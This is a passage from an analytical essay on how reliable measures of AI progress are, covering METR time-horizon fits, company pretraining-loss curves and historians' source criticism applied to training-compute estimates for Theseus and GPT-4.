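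Fitted curves that fell too slowly with task length made the trend too steep, because they underestimated the horizons of older, weaker models and overestimated those of newer, stronger ones. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so most of the data are successes, and a shallow curve through them reaches 50% success at too long a task. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so most of the data are failures, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at too short a task.

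The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours and 30 minutes to 11 hours and 59 minutes. A 20% error is about a third of a doubling, and there are more than 14 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so the uncorrected long-run growth rate was nearly right. A forecaster who used only the most recent models would have had a larger error in the growth rate, because the same third of a doubling would have been spread over far fewer doublings.

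The mistake had little effect on weaker models because METR had plenty of tasks both above and below their horizons. When a horizon is near the top of the range, the curve has little to hold it in place on one side, and small choices start to matter. METR's note shows this for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
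| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | Falls to 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to about 35% |

In the first result, a better record surprisingly shortens the model's 50% horizon, because of how the formula treats very easy tasks. A 43-second task is a thousandth as long as Opus 4.6's horizon. With a β of 1.5, the formula predicts that the model will fail such a task about 3 times in 100,000, so even one careless failure counts heavily against a steep curve. The program therefore fits a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures on easy tasks, a steeper curve fits, so the 50% horizon drops and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

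About 15% of the tasks are public, so their answers may have leaked. For most models, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception. A handful of public tasks, mainly four from RE-Bench, added nearly five hours to its horizon. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed those four tasks 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed them 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate because the four tasks involve improving a program's performance, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work in general.

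All these results lie inside METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its note, METR concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of formula. This is convincing for a single model's horizon but less convincing for a trend, because several of the alternative formulas lower recent horizons more than old ones.

### The stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

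METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length, measured in human time, makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis drops that assumption. It uses data on 26 models and a flexible curve, called a spline, to describe how difficulty changes with length. All the models share one spline, so every model's data help determine its shape.

METR had also tried splines, with a separate one for each model, but they did no better than the simpler formula. METR found that predictions improved when all the models shared one value of β. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this and used that version as their baseline.

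Their fuller statistical model gives every task its own difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes a human, its task family and a component specific to that task. It also accounts for the tendency of an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results. To compare the methods fairly, they fitted each one to part of the data and scored its predictions on the rest. The new estimates did better overall, and the improvement was greatest for the AI models whose horizons changed the most.

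In the analysis described earlier, difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes horizons in that range hard to estimate. If a model does about equally well on 5-minute and 20-minute tasks, a small change in its pass rate can change its horizon a lot. The same model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, had a horizon of nine minutes on METR's original tasks and four minutes on the revised set.

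The flat stretch also affects claims that progress sped up in 2024. Leading models crossed most of it between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Even if ability grew steadily, horizons would seem to jump across this stretch, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the tasks. The flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then, because by 2026 the best models' horizons were many times longer than 30 minutes, a range where the relation is again close to a straight line.

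### Why SWE-bench gave a faster trend

Kwa and colleagues tested their method on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of 500 software problems discussed in the section on benchmarks. They found another exponential trend, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for METR's own tasks over a similar recent period.

The most likely reason is the human times, which in SWE-bench Verified are people's estimates of how long each problem would take to fix rather than measured times. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may be too low, especially for the easy problems. Someone who knows a project can change a line of code in minutes, but a contractor first has to find the right line. On a hard problem, that search is a smaller share of the work.

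This kind of error makes growth look faster than it is. Older, weaker models solve mainly the easy problems, so their horizons are underestimated, while the horizons of newer, stronger models depend on the hard problems, where the estimates are more accurate.

An error large enough to explain the gap is plausible. Over a year, a doubling time of 70 days gives 5.2 doublings and one of 104 days gives 3.5, a difference of 1.7 doublings, or a factor of about 3.3. If the estimates for easy problems were too low by 3.3 times as much as those for hard ones, that alone would account for the faster trend. Differences of this size between groups clearly occur, since the gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's internal software problems was even larger.

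Kwa and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and leaked answers could also have raised the newer models' scores. But the comparison shows that the choice of human times can change a doubling time by a third, even when the scoring of the models stays the same.

### A working week in November 2026

By May 2026, the best models were almost too capable for Time Horizon 1.1 to measure. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. It had not published horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says it has limited capacity and doesn't offer the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, so a model may be missing because of METR's workload.

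On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added much longer tasks to the series. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling about every 110 days.

A crude check supports the new rate. The 50 minutes published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 and the 40-hour week published in November 2026 are 5.6 doublings apart, which over 20 months is also one doubling every 3.6 months. However, the two figures come from different task sets, and METR would have to adjust for the change before putting them on the same trend line.

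Growth this fast makes the oldest data less useful for forecasting. If horizons had doubled every 110 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-2's would have been about three thousandths of a second, hundreds of times shorter than METR measured. No plausible error in timing the SWAA tasks is that large. Either growth has sped up since 2019 or the newest horizon estimates are far too high, and a single trend line fitted to the whole period will not describe early or recent growth well.

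The new horizons depend even more on estimated task lengths than the old ones did. Faisal reports that most human times in the new set are estimates. If METR overestimated the length of the week-long tasks by a factor of two, and the older times were right, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 4.4 months instead of 3.6, still much shorter than the original seven months.

Secondhand reports can also introduce errors. Faisal writes that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months. The original study's main estimate was a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and only its trend for the most recent models was close to four. A reader who relied on Faisal's article could conclude that the growth rate had hardly changed since 2019.

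METR's new tasks also include some that need judgement and that software can't score. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the results. None was good enough to use. The best, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

The original study looked for a similar weakness by scoring its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If that still held, the measured time horizons would overstate what models can do on messy real work, but the doubling time would remain a fair guide to their progress. There are too few of the new judgement tasks to show how fast models are improving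 on them, so they can't yet show whether that pattern still holds.

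## Figures that AI companies publish about their own progress

METR can test any model that a company sells access to. But some measurements require the raw model from before the company turned it into a product, or tests that the company keeps private, so only the company can make them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of such measurements in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) shows how well OpenAI's models have predicted text since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with a similar curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

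### What pretraining loss measures

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as correct solutions to problems. Pretraining loss measures only what the model learned in the first stage.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester runs the model on a text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results with the sign reversed:

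loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several values from Pachocki's post, which convert into typical probabilities (geometric means) as follows:

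| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that produced major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

### Were the old models tested again?

The record covers 13 models, and its chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November 2026. The models are tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of its training data. According to the AI tools company Weights & Biases, OpenAI already relied on similar private code when it developed GPT-4.5, because models had seen too many public benchmark questions during training.

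OpenAI therefore had some older results it could have reused, but it seems to have tested the old models again. The overfeed.news summary gives GPT-3.5's loss as a result "on the current main evaluation dataset", whereas a score copied from OpenAI's 2022 files would be based on whatever text the company used then. The wording isn't conclusive, because the current dataset could be older than it sounds. A test date for each model would show whether OpenAI retested it.

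If OpenAI did retest them, its record has an advantage over most of the series described so far. OpenAI can still run the original GPT-3.5, whereas METR had to use a stand-in model. With a single test text, there was also no need to combine results from different tests, which Nordhaus and Epoch AI had to do.

### How METR got a factor of seven

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted pretraining loss over time with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They would have expected a slowdown under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute.

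They left the unreleased model out of the fit. This was sensible, because OpenAI's chart dates models by release or evaluation, and an unreleased model has only an evaluation date. Companies usually evaluate a model some time before releasing it, so mixing the two kinds of date would make recent progress look faster.

The factor of seven is uncertain because it comes from dividing by an early rate close to zero, so a small error in that rate changes the result a lot. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

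A forecaster needs the recent rate more than the ratio. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at 0.156 a year, but 2.7 years at 0.022 a year. The faster rate comes from only about nine months of data.

### Faults that could bend the curve

The early part of the record may be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse.

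If the new tokeniser needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives o3's loss as about 0.902. Loss would then have fallen by 0.027 a year over the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3, compared with 0.004 a year without this adjustment.

The 5% is hypothetical, but it shows that a small uncorrected change could hide most of the progress in those years and exaggerate the later acceleration. Such a change could not explain all of the acceleration, because 0.156 is still almost six times 0.027.

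Reasoning models can also make the early trend look too flat. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them from the same pretrained model or closely related ones. If the chart plots them separately, it shows roughly one measurement at three dates. Counting each pretraining run once, at the date it finished, would better show how fast pretraining is improving.

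Other faults would affect the newest models most. The test text is all code, so a company that puts more code into its training data can lower this loss without getting better at predicting other kinds of text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training data as one of the things developers ordinarily adjust. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models that write similar code would predict it more accurately. The training data could also include other files that contain near-copies of the test code. All of this is speculation, but any of these faults would look like an acceleration on the chart.

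The test text is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises all their losses together and has little effect on the trend. The bigger risk is that a small sample of one company's code doesn't represent text in general. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

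### Catching up after two flat years

The acceleration could also be real but temporary. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have made several quick gains by using computing power it couldn't exploit before. If so, the measurements are right, but extending the steep line would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

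Anthropic's curve gives some support to both readings. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. A similar change at a second company, measured on different code, makes it less likely that a fault in OpenAI's test text produced the whole acceleration. But Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which fits gw's account of a company catching up.

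Each company tests its models on its own code, so the two sets of values cannot be compared, and their slopes can be compared only roughly.

Capability scores show a similar difference in timing between the companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's thread still active in late 2026, finds that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did in late 2025. A forecaster who followed whichever company was in the lead could easily conclude that the whole field had sped up twice, although each company sped up only once.

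### When loss and capability disagree

The report on Kaplan's article by oaoage sets the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely moved. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the models without changing their loss. The same happened with Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Readers can check the scores for OpenAI's models at least roughly against Epoch AI's public index, which puts o3 at 147.

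In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in its own. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 155.1 in December and 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. The intervals around the last two scores are each more than four points wide, though, so a moderate change in pace could be too small to detect.

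METR's researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this in a research note on December 5. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as many steps of written reasoning, and a model can get better at this without any change in its loss. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from longer reasoning until 2025 and from pretraining after that, capability could have risen steadily throughout.

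Outsiders can test how well loss tracks capability by measuring the loss of open-weight models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. Closed models may behave differently, but a forecast based on loss alone would probably miss much of their progress too.

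### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

To judge that finding, an outsider would need to know which tests the index combines, how much each one counts, and whether Google has changed them over time. The choice of tests can decide whether an acceleration appears. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, rose in a straight line. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning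 has not focused on.

Google's steady index and OpenAI's falling loss are compatible because they measure different quantities at different companies, and OpenAI's own models showed both a sharp fall in loss and steady capability scores. Google's explanation for its gains is harder to assess. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. His claim could be consistent with the steady index if AI's help made up for other improvements becoming harder to find, but a single index can't separate the two effects.

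### What outsiders can check

Only the companies have the original models, private tests and training records, so nobody else could have produced these series. OpenAI also had reasons not to publish its figures. Pachocki writes that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The figures also show that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

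The timing is still a reason for caution, because OpenAI published the record after loss had begun to fall quickly. A year earlier, the same chart would have made pretraining look stalled. Pachocki was also arguing that companies should base shared safety limits partly on loss, while Kaplan's examples support Anthropic's preference for combining several measures. Both companies' figures may be accurate, but each company chose which ones to show.

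When a company withholds most of the data, readers depend on the trend line someone else chose. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic included a graph of the company's internal capability index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with other trend lines. The points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration lead to very different forecasts.

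Companies could easily disclose more. If OpenAI reported loss per character instead of per token, changes of tokeniser would no longer distort comparisons between models. Also testing the models on ordinary prose written after the newest model's training cutoff would show whether the acceleration is limited to code. OpenAI could also say which models share a pretraining run and when each run finished.

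Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Companies rarely disclose compute, but according to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, so Anthropic's recent progress can't have come simply from larger training runs than everyone else's.

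oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data on several measures with OpenAI and other developers. This would help the companies compare their models, but outsiders would depend on the companies as much as before. An independent organisation could do more for outsiders by keeping its own secret test text and measuring every company's pretrained models, old and new, on it.

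## What historians' source criticism asks of these data

Historians can seldom repeat a measurement. They depend on documents that others left, so they developed source criticism, a procedure for judging whether a document is genuine and whether its contents are credible. Forecasters who use old AI data are in much the same position. They cannot rerun an experiment from 1950 on the original machine, and only OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's training logs.

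### Who made the record, and from what

Historians have no agreed definition of their method, as *Historian's craft and economics* notes, but their manuals share many steps. Langlois and Seignobos (1906), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, divide the work into external and internal criticism. External criticism establishes who made a document, when, and which earlier documents the maker used. Internal criticism assesses the maker's accuracy and good faith, including whether they could have known the facts and whether they had a reason to misstate them. The historian then compares what different documents report about the same fact and works out how many of those reports are independent.

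Copying is the main danger in that last step. A statement that a hundred authors copied from one source is still one observation, and Langlois and Seignobos tell historians to treat witnesses as dependent until someone proves otherwise. They praise editors in Germany and England who print borrowed passages in small type. Such an edition shows at once that the *Flores historiarum*, a very popular English chronicle, comes almost entirely from two earlier works.

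AI datasets don't use small type to mark values copied from another source. Costa, for example, took training-compute values from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data, whose series is a processed version of Epoch AI's, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right. The historian Philip Curtin traced some often-repeated figures for the Atlantic slave trade through a longer chain of this kind to one journalist's account from the mid-19th century, as Vridar's *Understanding Historical Sources* (2015) recounts.

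Accounts can also lack independence without copying each other. One observer may record the same observation twice, or several observers may share an interest or a prejudice. AI companies all benefit from announcing high benchmark scores for their own models, so ten such announcements could all be too favourable.

Langlois and Seignobos treat perfect agreement between two accounts as a sign that they share a source, and trust partial agreement more. Their rule needs adjusting for numbers, because two people who correctly count 25 squares will both write 25. But two people who separately estimate an uncertain quantity should differ a little, so identical estimates suggest that one came from the other.

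When only one witness exists, the manual advises historians to attribute the statement to that witness by name and not to present it as fact. Historians often ignore this, so periods known from a single writer seem more certain than the French Revolution, which hundreds of people described in conflicting ways. The compute record has the same problem. An old machine with one value looks settled, while AlphaGo Zero looks doubtful because it has two values that differ 500-fold, even though analysts know far more about AlphaGo Zero.

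Averaging conflicting values doesn't solve the problem either. The midpoint of the two AlphaGo Zero figures on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, but that number is meaningless if the two figures count different things.

Too much suspicion also does damage. The manual's example is the scholar Jean Hardouin, who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks. A forecaster who rejected every value with an incomplete history would have hardly any data from before 2010.

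### Grades, margins and labels

Source criticism can tell a forecaster which numbers to distrust, but a forecast also needs to know how wrong they might be. Feinstein and Thomas (2001), in *A Plea for Errors*, argue that every historical series should come with margins of error. The person who compiled a series knows its weak points best, so that person should judge the margin for each component. Their model is Agatha Chapman, who graded her estimates of British wages and employment between the world wars:

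| Grade | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| A. Firm figures | less than 5% |
| B. Good estimates | 5–10% |
| C. Rough estimates | 10–25% |
| D. Conjectures | more than 25% |

By this standard, almost every training-compute estimate is a conjecture. Even Epoch AI's best grade, "Confident", allows the true value to be anywhere from a third of the recorded value to three times it.

The next step is to combine the margins. If a total V is the sum of X and Y, the standard errors combine as follows:

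σ_V² = σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2r σ_X σ_Y

Here r is the correlation between the two errors. Feinstein and Thomas take a national income made up of wages of 800, with a margin of 20%, and profits of 200, with a margin of 40%. If the errors are independent, the margin on the total is 17.9%. If they always run in the same direction, it is 24%, and if they always offset each other, it is 8%. Simon Kuznets in effect assumed that all the errors in his estimates of American income between the wars ran in the same direction, and got a margin of 18.6%. If he had assumed they were independent, he would have got 6.1%.

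So whether witnesses are independent directly affects the size of the error. It is also the part of the calculation that is hardest for a compiler to determine from the numbers.

The Maddison Project, which continues Angus Maddison's work on historical national incomes, considered this method and turned it down. Bolt and van Zanden (2013), in *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, explain that margins of error look objective but depend on subjective judgements. The project chose to label each estimate by its origin instead:

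- official estimates by statistical offices or international agencies
- historical estimates that use the same methods and a broad range of data
- historical estimates based on indirect proxies
- "guestimates"

Labels are easier to agree on, but they don't show how large an error is. Bolt and van Zanden say that some official estimates are very weak. Estimates of the same type can also differ widely, as two proxy-based series for Sierra Leone show. Between 1870 and 1950, income per person falls from $1,600 to $646 in one series and rises from $348 to $556 in the other.

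Feinstein and Thomas have a good answer to the charge of subjectivity. A reader who thinks a stated margin is too small can recalculate with a larger one, but can't recalculate anything from the word "tentative". A forecaster needs both the label and the margin, because the label helps them judge whether to believe the margin. Either is useful only if it is kept with the number it describes. According to Devec Subwiki's *Maddison Project*, the colours meant to mark the four groups never appeared in the 2013 spreadsheet.

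Error margins on measured data also don't cover assumptions about missing data, as Feinstein and Thomas found when they tried their method on Walther Hoffmann's index of British industrial output. Hoffmann's index gives growth of 3.2% to 4.4% a year for 1780–1801 once errors are included, while later historians put it at about 1.9%. For 1780, Hoffmann had data only for industries that made up 43% of output, and in effect assumed that the rest grew at the same rate. When Feinstein and Thomas gave the missing industries the slower growth found outside cotton, iron and steel, the range fell to 1.2% to 2.5%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the dispute comes from what each side assumed about the unmeasured industries, and no plausible error in the measured ones explains it.

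### When "unknown" becomes "no"

A dispute about religion shows how much such an assumption can mislead readers who don't know about it. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to test the theory that belief in gods who care about human morality helped large societies form by encouraging strangers to cooperate. The study covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that such gods appeared only after a society had grown to about a million people.

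Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, then read the analysis code. In Seshat, 490 of the 801 records on moralizing gods (61%) were marked "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code changed all of them to "absent", and the paper based on that analysis did not mention the change.

Very few of the absences of moralizing gods in the data were real observations. Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between missing and absent records, which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 known records were absences. Moralizing gods were therefore present in about 96% of the known records but in only 37% of the data that Whitehouse and colleagues analysed.

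The study's definition of moralizing gods required written evidence, so small societies without writing were nearly always recorded as unknown and then treated as absent. In the data, moralizing gods first appear in Hawaii when Europeans arrive and write about them, although research on Polynesian societies suggests that the beliefs were older. Moving the first appearance in every region back by one century, the smallest step in the data, reversed the result.

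The reversal is less solid than it sounds. In six of the twelve regions tested, the first record coincides with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. When Beheim and colleagues left those regions out, moving the dates by one century made no clear difference, and they had to move them by 300 years to get a reversal. Analysing only the known records is also a weak test, because 96% of them are "present" and they therefore contain almost no information about when the beliefs were absent.

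Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021, according to a note that Keio University (2019), where one of the lead researchers works, added to its original announcement. The corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, uses an expanded database and reports that the main findings do not change significantly. Like Whitehouse and colleagues, the critics have a stake in the dispute, since several of them work on another database of religious history. The expanded database may support the original conclusion, which the 2019 data could not support.

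Forecasters can make the same mistake with AI data. One who reads "no known run larger than Grok 4's" as "no larger run" will conclude that growth in compute stopped in July 2025. Abilities also enter the record when someone tests for them, which may be well after models acquired them, just as Hawaiian gods entered Seshat when someone wrote about them.

Filling in a missing value can still be the right choice. Feinstein and Thomas quote the economist Austin Robinson's remark that there is "no reason to regard zero as a closer approximation" than a reasonable guess. METR gave GPT-2 zeros on long tasks without testing it, which is defensible because GPT-2's results on short tasks predict those zeros and because METR disclosed them.

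### A mechanical mouse from 1950

The oldest compute figure in Epoch AI's table is the 40 FLOP for Theseus, the mechanical mouse at Bell Laboratories. The mathematician Claude Shannon built it and described a maze-solving machine of this kind at a conference in New York in March 1951. Shannon is an excellent source on the machine because he designed the circuit, was speaking to scientists who could watch it run, and had no obvious reason to misstate the size of the maze.

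But Shannon did not report a number of training operations. The idea of comparing machines that way came decades later, so an analyst, not Shannon, produced the figure. It probably comes from the shape of the maze, a five-by-five grid with 40 places where a wall can stand between neighbouring squares. Learning the maze means finding out which of those places are blocked, so 40 is a reasonable count of what the mouse had to learn.

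Other counts are just as reasonable. The machine worked by storing the direction in which the mouse last left each square, which takes 50 bits for 25 squares with four possible directions each. Counting every move during exploration would give a number that depends on where Shannon put the walls and where the mouse started, and it could easily reach the hundreds. Counting floating-point operations, as the column heading requires, gives zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic chart.

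The dates also deserve a check. When Epoch AI knows only a model's year, it enters July 1, and when it knows the year and month, it enters the 15th. This rule is sensible, and half a year hardly matters for a machine from 1950. But the date column alone doesn't show whether a July 1 is the actual date or a filled-in one.

Theseus and its approximate date merit Chapman's grade A. The figure of 40 merits only a D, and on the Maddison Project's scale it is an estimate from an indirect proxy. A fair margin of error would be a factor of ten in either direction. That is just over three doublings, out of about 83 between Theseus and Grok 4, so even a poor value has little effect on a trend that long. It would matter more in a trend fitted only to the machines of the 1950s and 1960s.

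### GPT-4

OpenAI is the best source on GPT-4, but in its technical report of March 2023 it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI's training compute figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to come from another source.

The most detailed account appeared in July 2023 in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. It reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32–36% of their peak speed. The peak speed of an A100 is 312 trillion operations a second, so the middle of those ranges gives

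25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's value is within a few per cent of this, which suggests that it comes from the same report. SemiAnalysis did not name its informants, so outsiders can't judge whether the informants saw the training run or heard about it from someone else.

The newsletter also reported that GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ again. The two methods agree, but all their inputs come from one article, so the agreement only shows that this one source is consistent with itself. An informant who knew only the total could have worked out some of the other numbers from it.

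Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, may be a second witness. In a March 2024 speech, he described a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters that had taken three to five months to train on 25,000 A100-generation chips. Nvidia sold the chips, so Huang could have had direct knowledge. However, SemiAnalysis had published the same chip count and nearly the same model size eight months earlier. Under Langlois and Seignobos's rule, Huang's figures count as a copy until someone shows otherwise.

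Here, as for Kuznets, the size of the total error depends on whether the individual errors are independent. Suppose the chip count and the training time could each be off by a factor of 1.3, and utilisation by a factor of 1.4. Because these three numbers are multiplied together, the formula for combining errors applies to their logarithms, and independent errors would put the total within a factor of about 1.65. If one mistaken informant exaggerated all three, the total could be off by a factor of 2.4.

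The cost of training provides a better check. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The reported run adds up to 57 million chip-hours, or $114 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The agreement is loose, because the price is an assumption and Altman may have included other costs. But Altman was in a position to know the cost, and SemiAnalysis's informants did not control it. Langlois and Seignobos value this sort of partial match.

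Cost and hardware also rule out most of the range that Epoch AI's "speculative" grade allows. The run would have cost under $4 million at the low end and taken 25,000 A100s eight years at the high end. A range of a factor of three either way is more realistic.

The estimate's close fit with the trend between GPT-3 and later models should carry no weight in this assessment. Historians do accept that facts can support each other by fitting together, like the dates and places on a king's journey. But a forecaster who accepts a value because it fits the trend cannot then use it as evidence for the trend.

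GPT-4's value is therefore also a D on Chapman's scale. It is probably much closer to the truth than the figure for Theseus, because the quantity at least has a clear definition. OpenAI could settle the matter by disclosing the actual value.

### Seven systems out of 62

Tracing two entries takes a few pages, and the compute record has more than 1,400. Costa's audit of 62 systems, which covers evidence up to August 12, 2026, gives an idea of how the wider record would fare. Costa chose the systems mostly because they were important or had the records that a planned forecast needed, so the audit's percentages describe only those 62 systems.

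Of the 62 systems, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. All the METR horizons in the sample are for closed models, while most of the compute estimates are for open-weight ones. A forecaster who wants to know how fast horizons grow with compute has seven data points, all from companies that disclosed enough for an estimate. Costa argues that the gaps in the data are unlikely to be random, since disclosure depends on the developer and the year. Dropping the incomplete systems would mean assuming that secretive companies use compute in the same way as open ones.

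Costa also measured how many separate witnesses the record contains. METR's 52 of the 71 quantitative events make up 73.2%. To turn such shares into an effective number of sources, Costa squared each source's share, added the squares and divided one by the sum:

1 ÷ 0.542 = 1.85

The record lists 16 sources, but by this measure it is only as varied as a record split evenly among 1.85 sources. Only six of the 71 events came from peer-reviewed publications.

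The count probably overstates METR's share. Costa has 52 METR horizons, a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems. Both horizons for a system come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so a historian would count them as one observation. Counting each system once lowers METR's share to 58% and raises the effective number of sources to about 2.9. A sample with more ordinary benchmarks would raise that number further. Even so, Costa points out that there is no overlapping long-running programme that could be used to estimate a bias in METR's methods.

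### A provenance record

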